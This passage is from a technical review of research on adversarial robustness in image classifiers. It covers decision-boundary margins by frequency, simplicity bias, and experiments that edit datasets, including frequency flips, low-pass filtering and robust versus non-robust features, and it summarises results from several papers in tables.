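Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the switch occurs because a network tends to place all training samples with the same label in a single connected decision region, a part of the input space in which the network gives the same answer. An earlier study had found that trained image classifiers have connected decision regions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add the conjecture that, where possible, a straight path within the region joins any two of the samples.

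The linear solution satisfies the conjecture, because all the positive samples lie on one side of a flat boundary. But this boundary is hard to find when $\epsilon$ is small. A straight line between the positive groups at 0 and 20 passes the negative group at 10 at a distance of only $2\epsilon$. The boundary has to fit into that gap along the whole length of the dataset, so its slope can be at most about $\epsilon/50$, or about 0.002 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $\epsilon = 1$. The conjecture explains the switch if, somewhere between these values of $\epsilon$, the gap becomes wide enough for gradient descent to find the boundary.

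Differences in scale could also explain it. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, and the samples vary far more along $u_2$ than along $u_1$. The network may therefore fail to learn a small linear feature because the feature contributes little to the early updates, whatever the shape of the decision regions. Under both explanations, the network should learn the linear feature once it is large enough, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues accept that other tendencies of the training algorithm might cause the same effect.

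The NeurIPS referee who doubted that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had established causation in real images also thought their synthetic data was too simple to rule out other causes. Another referee complained that the paper did not explain why the synthetic problem had the structure it did. The two-feature dataset shows that a small shift can change which feature a network uses, but it cannot show that adversarial training causes such a shift in photographs.

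### From a fixed shift to adversarial training

The following calculation shows how an attack could trigger the switch. It is an illustration, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not run it as an experiment. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 1 and the network uses the linear feature, so the boundary lies about 1 away from the samples. An attack with a budget of 0.9 pushes every sample along $u_1$ towards the boundary, to +0.1 or −0.1. The shifted samples are the two-feature dataset with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a network trained on them from scratch would use the alternating feature. The original samples have not moved along $u_2$, so they now lie about 5 from the nearest boundary. A shift of 0.9 has increased the margin by 4. (If $\epsilon$ is the distance between the classes here too, all the distances along $u_1$, including the shift, are half as large.)

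In the synthetic example, the margin grows most along $u_1$, the direction of the shift, whereas in the CIFAR-10 runs it grew most at high frequencies, where the perturbations had hardly any content. Moving samples along $u_1$ can also make a network ignore $u_2$, but only if the move enlarges the linear feature, and an attack shrinks it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rely on a more general point, that a small shift in one direction can greatly change the margin in a perpendicular one. The synthetic experiment supports that point but does not explain why low-frequency perturbations would make a network drop high-frequency features.

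Adversarial training computes new perturbations at every step, which makes it harder to explain why the network does not return to the linear feature. Once the network stops using that feature, moving a sample along $u_1$ no longer raises the loss, so the attack moves it along $u_2$ instead. The linear feature is then back at full size in the training data. A network trained from scratch on those samples would probably choose it again, and the attack would hide it again.

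The training objective partly explains this. Ordinary training can fit all the samples with either boundary. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the attack, and an attack with a budget of 0.9 leaves the samples 0.1 from the linear boundary but 4.1 from the alternating one. If the difference between the logits grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, it has to grow 41 times as fast in the linear classifier as in the alternating one to reach the same loss. Without an attack, it has to grow only 5 times as fast.

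If the network partly returns to the linear feature, the attack shrinks that feature again as soon as the network relies on it heavily, because moving samples along $u_1$ then raises the loss. Light use of the feature does no harm. The boundary with the largest margin is slightly tilted and uses both features. It lies halfway between a positive group at $(1, 0)$ and its negative neighbour at $(-1, 10)$, at a distance of 5.10 from each, compared with 5 for a boundary that ignores the linear feature. The network can therefore gain about 2% in margin by using the linear feature a little, but would lose most of its margin by relying on it alone.

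These arguments explain why a network might keep using the alternating feature once it has learned it, but they don't show that adversarial training would lead the network to learn it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a new network on each fixed dataset. An adversarially trained network that starts with the linear feature would instead have to learn eleven cuts while the attack kept changing the samples.

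### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that adversarial training can fail to make such a change. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using only that feature. A linear feature needs one piece. A feature in which the classes alternate over five bands, or slabs, needs four, and one with seven slabs needs six. The alternating feature in the two-feature dataset would need eleven.

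The main synthetic datasets have 50 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. In LMS-5, one coordinate is linear and 49 have five slabs. In MS-(5,7), one coordinate has five slabs and 49 have seven. An image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs zeros with cars and the other pairs ones with trucks, so either the digit or the vehicle alone is enough to identify the class.

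Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values with those from randomly chosen samples, which removed the feature's connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Score after scrambling the simplest feature | Score after scrambling all the others |
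|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Linear | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | Five slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest feature, though they could learn the others. Without the simplest feature in the synthetic data, they reached 100% accuracy using the rest. GoogLeNet, one of the image classifiers tested, reached 95.4% on the vehicle photographs alone. Even a network with 2,000 hidden units and 249 complex features available relied only on the simple one.

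The networks kept this preference even when it lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-slab coordinate could predict all of them. The networks still used the linear coordinate and reached about 95% on test data, although Shah and colleagues had searched over the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer prefers a linear feature in a simplified dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined the bias in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and established it for such networks.

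These results agree with the claim that boundaries form only along discriminative features, but they fit the two-feature experiment less well. In that experiment, the network relied on the simple linear feature when $\epsilon$ was above 0.5, even at $\epsilon = 1$, where the alternating feature had five times the margin. Below 0.2, however, it relied on the alternating feature, which needs eleven cuts instead of one. The number of linear pieces alone would not predict this. The difference may be due to scale. The informative coordinates in LMS-5 and MS-(5,7) all run from −1 to 1, whereas the alternating feature in the two-feature dataset covers 110 units and the linear one less than half a unit.

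Shah and colleagues then applied adversarial training to fully connected networks on their datasets. When the data contained several simple features, this made the networks combine them, which increased the margin somewhat. However, the networks remained invariant to all the complex features and did not reach the greatest possible robustness. This differs from the worked example, where an attack on the simple feature was supposed to make the network use the complex one.

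The structure of the data explains at least part of this. In LMS-5, samples lie between 0.1 and 1 from the midpoint of the linear coordinate, averaging 0.55. In a five-slab coordinate, the slabs are 0.24 wide with gaps of 0.2, so a sample is between 0.1 and 0.34 from the nearest cut. Replacing the linear feature with a single slab feature would usually reduce the margin, so the network would have to combine many slab features to gain robustness. Using all 49 would give roughly seven times the margin of one. In the two-feature dataset, the network needs to learn only one new feature to raise its margin from 1 to 5.

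The result therefore limits the proposed mechanism without contradicting it. Hiding a feature may make a network stop using it, but the network does not necessarily replace it with a more complex one. The explanation for CIFAR-10 does not require such a replacement, because a network that stopped using high-frequency features could still classify with the low-frequency ones.

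## Experiments that edit image datasets

The features of real images are unknown, so a large margin at high frequencies could come from either a lack of useful information there or the network itself. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image and pool the results over neighbouring positions. Pooling blurs fine detail, so such a network might ignore high frequencies whatever images it learned from. To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the images, trained the same architectures in the same way, and measured the margins again.

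### Swapping low and high frequencies

In the first experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues exchanged the low and high frequencies of every image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their program computes an image's DCT coefficients, flips the table of coefficients once horizontally and once vertically, and transforms the result back into pixels:

$$x' = \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{flip}(\mathrm{DCT}(x))\big).$$

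In a 32 by 32 image, the flip moves the frequency coefficient at (0, 0) to (31, 31), so the value that set the image's average brightness now sets the strength of the finest checkerboard pattern. A second flip restores the original, so the edit destroys no information. It also preserves the distance between any two images, because it only reorders their coefficients. The classes are as far apart as before but differ at other frequencies.

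Networks learned the flipped images nearly as well as the originals. LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified 99.34% of flipped MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.35% of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of three larger networks fell by between 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to 68.12%, but the researchers stopped its training at epoch 68 of a planned 90 to save computation, so full training may have narrowed the gap.

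On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins changed with the data. After the flip, the boundary was close to the images at high frequencies and far away at low ones. If the margins depended only on the network, they would have stayed large at high frequencies. The new margins were not an exact mirror image of the old ones, so the architecture or the training algorithm probably has some influence too.

The flip is an informative test only because the networks are convolutional. It rotates or reflects the input space, so a fully connected network whose random initial weights favour no direction would learn the same boundary, rotated or reflected with the data, and its margins would follow the data automatically.

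CIFAR-10 showed little change because the ordinary network's margins are roughly even and so look much the same in reverse. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the evenness as a sign that the network uses features at all frequencies. A NeurIPS referee of their paper asked whether the blurriness of CIFAR-10 images might be the reason. With adversarial training, the margins on CIFAR-10 visibly flipped.

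The flip moves all the variation at a given frequency along with the class information, and photographs vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones. The experiment therefore does not show whether the boundary follows the class information or just the frequencies at which the images vary most. Variation alone did not produce a nearby boundary in the two-feature dataset, where a network could ignore a direction in which the samples covered 110 units. But that dataset was synthetic, and the network was fully connected.

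### Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10

If the CIFAR-10 boundary is close at high frequencies because the network uses features there, deleting those features should move the boundary farther away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues created a low-pass version of the dataset by keeping only the 16 by 16 block of lowest frequencies in each image, a quarter of the coefficients, and setting the rest to zero.

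They trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, on the filtered images and measured its margins on ordinary test images. The high-frequency margins became large. In the highest-frequency block, the margin exceeded 5.05, about ten times the usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, for 95% of the images.

The researchers also trained networks on each version of the dataset and tested them on the other. The table includes two more convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

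| Network | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on originals | Trained on low-pass, tested on low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

A DenseNet-121 trained on images without high frequencies lost only about 3 points of accuracy on the original test images. The ordinary DenseNet-121 lost 66 points on test images without high frequencies. Filtering moves an image only in high-frequency directions, so whenever it changes the network's answer, a decision boundary must lie between the original and filtered images. This confirms, without relying on DeepFool, that the ordinary network had boundaries in those directions.

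The networks trained on low-pass filtered images scored slightly higher on the original images than on filtered ones. A network perfectly invariant to high frequencies would have scored the same on both, so these networks still respond to them a little.

The size of the effect depends on the architecture. Filtering the test images lowered the accuracy of the ordinary VGG-19 by 28 points, ResNet-18 by 43 points and DenseNet-121 by 66 points, although all three had learned from the same images. Training without high frequencies lowered each network's accuracy on the original test images by only 3 to 5 points. The amount of useful information at high frequencies therefore does not determine how heavily a network relies on it. The paper gives a single accuracy for each combination, so variation between training runs may account for part of the differences between architectures.

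Further training can also move an existing boundary away from the data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the DenseNet-121 they had trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and trained it for a few more epochs on the low-pass images, with a small learning rate. The high-frequency margins again became large, and the network classified 90.79% of the test images correctly.

### Removing the low frequencies from MNIST

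MNIST allows the opposite test, because networks trained on it rely mostly on low frequencies. Keeping only the lowest-frequency 14 by 14 block of coefficients from each 28 by 28 image caused no drop in test accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then deleted that block, leaving the other three-quarters of the coefficients.

A ResNet-18 trained on these high-pass digits classified 98.71% of high-pass test digits correctly, while one trained on ordinary MNIST classified only 15.73% of them correctly. The network trained on high-pass digits had larger margins at low frequencies and used high-frequency features that networks trained on ordinary MNIST did not use.

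The high frequencies of MNIST therefore contain nearly enough information to solve the task, but ordinary training makes little use of it. Similarly, the networks in the synthetic experiments did not use features that they could have learned.

The high-pass ResNet-18 was not completely invariant to the deleted frequencies. On ordinary digits, which retain their low frequencies, it scored 88.38%, ten points lower than on high-pass digits. LeNet lost only about two points in the same comparison.

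### Removing and restoring the data

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made boundaries disappear and return within one network. They first trained a DenseNet-121 on the low-pass version of CIFAR-10 together with a high-pass version that kept only the 16 by 16 block of highest frequencies. They then trained it for 30 epochs on the low-pass images alone, and for another 30 epochs on both sets.

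| Stage | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| After 30 epochs on low-pass only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| After 30 more epochs on both | 86.10% | 59.11% |

In the second stage, accuracy on the high-pass images fell to chance for ten classes, and the high-frequency margins became very large. When the high-pass images returned to the training data, the high-frequency boundaries largely came back. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues connect this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new. On their account, a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that support it.

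The old boundaries had barely reduced accuracy on the low-pass images, so accuracy alone gave little reason to remove them. Weight decay, which the researchers used for their image networks, may have helped remove them, because it shrinks weights that the current data do not keep large. Theorems about directions in which the training data do not vary at all are also relevant here.

### Whether features cause small margins

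A NeurIPS referee called the causal claim "only tenuously substantiated". Small margins and discriminative features might occur at the same frequencies for some unknown reason, without one causing the other.

In their published reply, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that the edits rule out two possible confounding factors, the architecture and the training algorithm. The flip experiment changed only the data, and the margins changed with them. In the low-pass experiment, removing the information at certain frequencies made the network invariant at those frequencies. They conclude that the information in the data must cause the margins.

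The referee was reassured enough to withdraw the main objection, but advised distinguishing more clearly between cause and association. Another referee of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues raised the score on condition that the final version address all possible confounding factors.

The experiments refute the idea that the architecture or algorithm alone determines where the boundary is close, because the same kind of network had small margins at opposite ends of the frequency spectrum depending on the images. But the edits changed class information and other variation together. Filtering removes both at high frequencies, and flipping moves both. A network might become invariant to some directions because the data no longer varies along them, whether or not the lost variation was related to the class.

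A more precise test would replace the high frequencies of each training image with those of another image chosen at random. The high frequencies would vary as much as before but would no longer predict the label. If the high-frequency margins still grew, the loss of class information would be the likely cause. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report no such test, and Modas repeated the original argument in his 2022 thesis without one.

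### Robust and non-robust features

Earlier experiments did change the link between image patterns and labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks succeed because networks use patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

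$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has done the most damage that the set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.5. If an attack can lower it by 0.2 on every image, the average under attack is 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attack can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class. Relying on this second, non-robust feature makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary images but less accurate under attack.

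To test whether robustness depends on the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that was meant to contain only robust features. For each training image $x$, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as $x$. By "represented" they mean the activations $g$ in the network's second-to-last layer, from which it computes the logits:

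$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The new image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Features that the adversarially trained network did not use should stay as they were in the random starting image, and so be unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained networks on both datasets with ordinary training and tested them on the original test images, with perturbations limited in the $\ell_2$ norm.

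| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Ordinary training on the edited images produced classifiers with a substantial part of the robustness that normally requires adversarial training. This suggests that a classifier's vulnerability depends partly on which features its training data contain.

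### Images with apparently wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features on their own. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image, changing it by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm, until an ordinary network classified it as a target class, and then relabeled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be relabeled "frog" even though it still looked like a dog to a person.

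They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. When the targets were chosen at random, the visible content of a training image was almost useless for predicting its label, but the new network still classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%.

In another version, each class was given one fixed target label, so all dogs were labeled frogs and all frogs were labeled horses. The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly, and a network that relied on it would call every real dog a frog. The network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the fixed target. Much of what it had learned from the perturbations therefore applied to real photographs.

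The result depends on which network is used to create the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, the new network trained on the fixed-target version was correct only 5.8% of the time and predicted the fixed target 65.5% of the time. A perturbation within the size limit rarely changes an adversarially trained network's prediction, so it adds few features of the target class, and the new network learned from the visible content instead.

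Perturbations can also add a little visible content from the target class. In a 2019 discussion of the paper in the online journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh found that this added content accounts for a small amount of the accuracy in the random-target version. It cannot explain the fixed-target result, because there the visible content mostly indicates the wrong class.

These datasets partly supply the control that the frequency experiments lack, because they change the link between features and labels while keeping almost all of the images' original variation. The results also support the idea that boundaries form along discriminative features, since another network learned about the classes from the perturbations that moved images across a boundary. But they do not show that boundaries form only along those features, because Ilyas and colleagues did not measure margins in uninformative directions.

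### How far the features are useful

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on their relabelled datasets gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The network trained on their robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

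Researchers disagree about why this gap exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Li, Wang and colleagues, concludes that robust features alone may not be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues argue that the dataset never contained only robust features. They repeated the construction using the network trained on the robust dataset, and the new images looked much more like the non-robust dataset than the robust one. The network had apparently found non-robust features in images made to exclude them. If so, the construction reduces a network's access to such features without removing them, and the gap provides little evidence of how robust a network could be without them.

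*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also tests whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. The features were much less useful to self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore regard them as shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This limits the claim that such features are a general property of images but doesn't contradict the explanation of adversarial training, which only requires that the features help a supervised network distinguish classes.

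### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran's article in the *Distill* discussion, is a more direct challenge. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on these examples could not learn to classify real images.

Crawford and colleagues reproduced this result with an attack that has two aims. It looks for a perturbed image that the attacked network $f$ assigns to the target class $t$, while the average $\tilde f$ of several other networks still gives the original class $y$:

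$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f(x'), t\big) + \ell\big(\tilde f(x'), y\big).$$

The other networks have the same architecture and training data as $f$ but different random initial weights. When Crawford and colleagues relabelled images perturbed in this way and trained on them, test accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

Adversarial examples that fooled only one network also behaved differently from ordinary ones when the researchers slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the images. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network still assigned ordinary adversarial examples to their target class 95.1% of the time. It did so for only 3.9% of the examples that fooled one network, and classified 85.7% of them correctly. Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs and attribute them to irregular blind spots in a particular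 network.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim only that useful non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, which will remain unless training discourages networks from using them. But the examples contradict a literal reading of the stronger claim by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that boundaries form only along discriminative features.

Bugs would matter little if they appeared only when an attacker deliberately searched for them. To estimate how common they are, Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with ordinary PGD and compared the outputs of four other networks before and after each successful perturbation. On their scale, 0 means the outputs did not change, and 1 means they changed as much as they differ between typical images of the two classes. The last column shows how many successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10.

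| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy under attack | Examples that hardly affected the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most of the successful examples were specific to one network. DeepFool measures margins by looking for the shortest perturbation, which may therefore often lead to a bug. The estimate assumes that networks with different initial weights learn the same features. It would count a real feature as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it, so the estimated share of bugs may be too high.

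Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation made a network less vulnerable to bugs but did not make the features it shared with other networks harder to alter. This method seeks weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly. It lowered the share of bugs at a budget of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61 and also made the network more resistant to bugs at small budgets.

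Adversarial training therefore does more than hide non-robust features. Part of the increase in margin may come from removing irregularities in the boundary. The flip and low-pass results still show that margins depend strongly on the data, because irregularities specific to one network would not by themselves make the margins change with the edited frequencies. But a small margin in one direction for a single image does not prove that the network uses a discriminative feature in that direction.

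## Measurements of adversarially trained networks

The dataset edits deliberately removed or moved features. Adversarial training perturbs the images only slightly, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the directions in which it changed the decision boundary. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps per image and used the adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table lists one network per dataset, with perturbation budgets in the $\ell_2$ norm.

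| Network and dataset | Budget | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

These robust accuracies are not comparable with the leaderboard's because the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was twice the usual one and the attack was PGD instead of AutoAttack.

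### Margins and training perturbations by frequency

The adversarially trained networks had much larger margins than ordinary networks, and on all three datasets the largest increase was at high frequencies. CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence, because the ordinary network's margins were roughly even across frequencies, while the adversarially trained network's were much larger at high frequencies than at low ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network did not use high-frequency features that the ordinary network had used. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 showed the same pattern, and the margins were nearly the same on training and test images.

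The researchers also measured the frequencies in the training perturbations. In each epoch of the DenseNet-121 run, they computed the energy, or squared length, of the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each DCT block. The energy stayed at low frequencies throughout training, with hardly any at high ones.

So training had moved the images mostly in low-frequency directions, while the boundary had receded most in the perpendicular, high-frequency directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this with the switch between features in their two-feature synthetic dataset, and infer that low-frequency perturbations can hide high-frequency features from the network.

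### The same measurements on flipped images

The researchers repeated the procedure on flipped images, in which low and high frequencies are exchanged. PGD normally keeps colour values between 0 and 1, but a flipped image has no such natural limits. The program therefore flipped each perturbation back, applied the colour limits to the original form of the image, and flipped the result again. It alternated this step with enforcing the limit on the perturbation's length for five rounds, using Dykstra's algorithm to approximate the nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits.

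Both measurements reversed when the CIFAR-10 data was flipped. The training perturbations had their energy at high frequencies and hardly any at low ones, and the adversarially trained network had its largest margins at low frequencies. The pattern therefore depends on the data, as it did after ordinary training on MNIST and ImageNet.

The architecture still affected how robust the networks became. The first two columns of figures in the table give standard accuracy after ordinary training, and the last two give robust accuracy after adversarial training.

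| Network and dataset | Ordinary, original images | Ordinary, flipped images | Adversarial, original images | Adversarial, flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.35% | 99.34% | 76.01% | 74.68% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.53% | 99.52% | 80.26% | 81.97% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 89.39% | 87.42% | 50.15% | 35.64% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 88.67% | 52.38% | 37.24% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 91.19% | 54.86% | 42.32% |

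Flipping the frequencies of CIFAR-10 images lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by at most 2 points, but it lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 12 to 15 points. A learner that handled all frequencies equally well would have become equally robust on both versions of the dataset. Convolutional networks seem to learn robust features more easily when those features are coarse patterns. Part of the loss may come from the training settings, which the researchers did not tune for the flipped data.

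### Other frequency studies

Several groups have found the same shift on CIFAR-10 with other methods. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reported that successful perturbations of an ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those of an adversarially trained network were biased towards low ones. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lin and colleagues filtered the test images, keeping only a central square of low frequencies from each image's Fourier transform, and measured how much accuracy three ResNet-18 networks lost. The first network had ordinary training, the second had ordinary training on low-pass images (a 16 by 16 square), and the third had adversarial training.

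| CIFAR-10 network | 8 × 8 square | 16 × 16 square | Unfiltered images | Unfiltered, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.93% | 46.71% | 94.43% | 0.00% |
| Trained on low-pass images | 45.29% | 91.45% | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarially trained | 57.82% | 78.63% | 81.98% | 51.69% |

Removing three-quarters of the frequencies lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 48 points and the adversarially trained network's by 3 points. This confirms, without a search for the boundary, that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 makes a network nearly insensitive to high frequencies. The ordinary network's accuracy after the removal, 46.71%, is close to the 46.99% that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 with their DCT filter.

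The pattern is weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. Keeping only a 32 by 32 square of low frequencies lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 46.64% to 32.18%, so the network still used much high-frequency information.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that adversarial training's shift of vulnerability from high to low frequencies is largely specific to CIFAR-10. They attacked networks with perturbations limited to a single frequency. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, networks were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies with or without adversarial training, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum.

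The difference seems to come from the images. When Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 evidently has enough useful information at other frequencies to compensate. This agrees with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' measurements of ordinary networks, whose margins were even across frequencies on CIFAR-10 and small only at low frequencies on ImageNet.

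Studies disagree about what adversarial training does at low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that margins grew there too, though by less than at higher frequencies. But Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the best defences from a 2017 NeurIPS competition and found the adversarially trained ones about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost some robustness to low-frequency perturbations.

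The studies' methods may account for much of this. Sharma and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, which is large enough to make low-frequency perturbations visible, and a defence can fail at that size even if its margins have grown. The 2022 study added fixed wave patterns to the images and counted errors. A network with lower standard accuracy makes more errors before any pattern is added, so its total can be higher even where its boundary has moved away from the images.

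These measurements all come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, may have different profiles.

### Whether low-frequency shifts hide high-frequency features

The low-frequency perturbations may not have caused the boundary to recede at high frequencies. The attack could use any frequency, and its perturbations may have been low-frequency only because the network did not rely on high frequencies. If the network had begun to rely on a fragile high-frequency feature, the next perturbations would have altered it.

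The possibility of a high-frequency attack can shape a classifier even when the perturbations contain little high-frequency energy, as a small calculation illustrates. Suppose images have two features. The low-frequency feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The high-frequency feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is smaller but more reliable. The attack can move an image by up to 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm. Each row of the table describes the linear classifier that is most accurate when the training attack can change only the features named. The margin is for an image at its class average, and the last column allows the attack to change both features.

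| Features the training attack can change | Weights, low : high | High-frequency margin | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1 : 40 | 0.125 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 1 : 0.2 | 5.0 | 84.6% | 69.5% |
| Low-frequency only | 1 : 80 | 0.11 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| High-frequency only | 1 : 0 | No boundary | 84.1% | 69.1% |

When the attack can change both features, it puts 96% of its energy into the low-frequency one, but the high-frequency margin still grows fortyfold, to ten times the budget. The remaining 4% is enough to shift the high-frequency feature by 0.1, which cancels its average value. An attack with "hardly any" high-frequency content may therefore still hide a small feature.

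The third row shows that low-frequency shifts do not imply high-frequency invariance. If the attack cannot change the high-frequency feature, the classifier relies on it even more than after ordinary training. The example also shows why the perturbations could have been at low frequencies from the start. After one gradient step from zero, the weights are proportional to the class averages, 1 and 0.1, so an attack on that classifier puts about 99% of its energy into the low-frequency feature.

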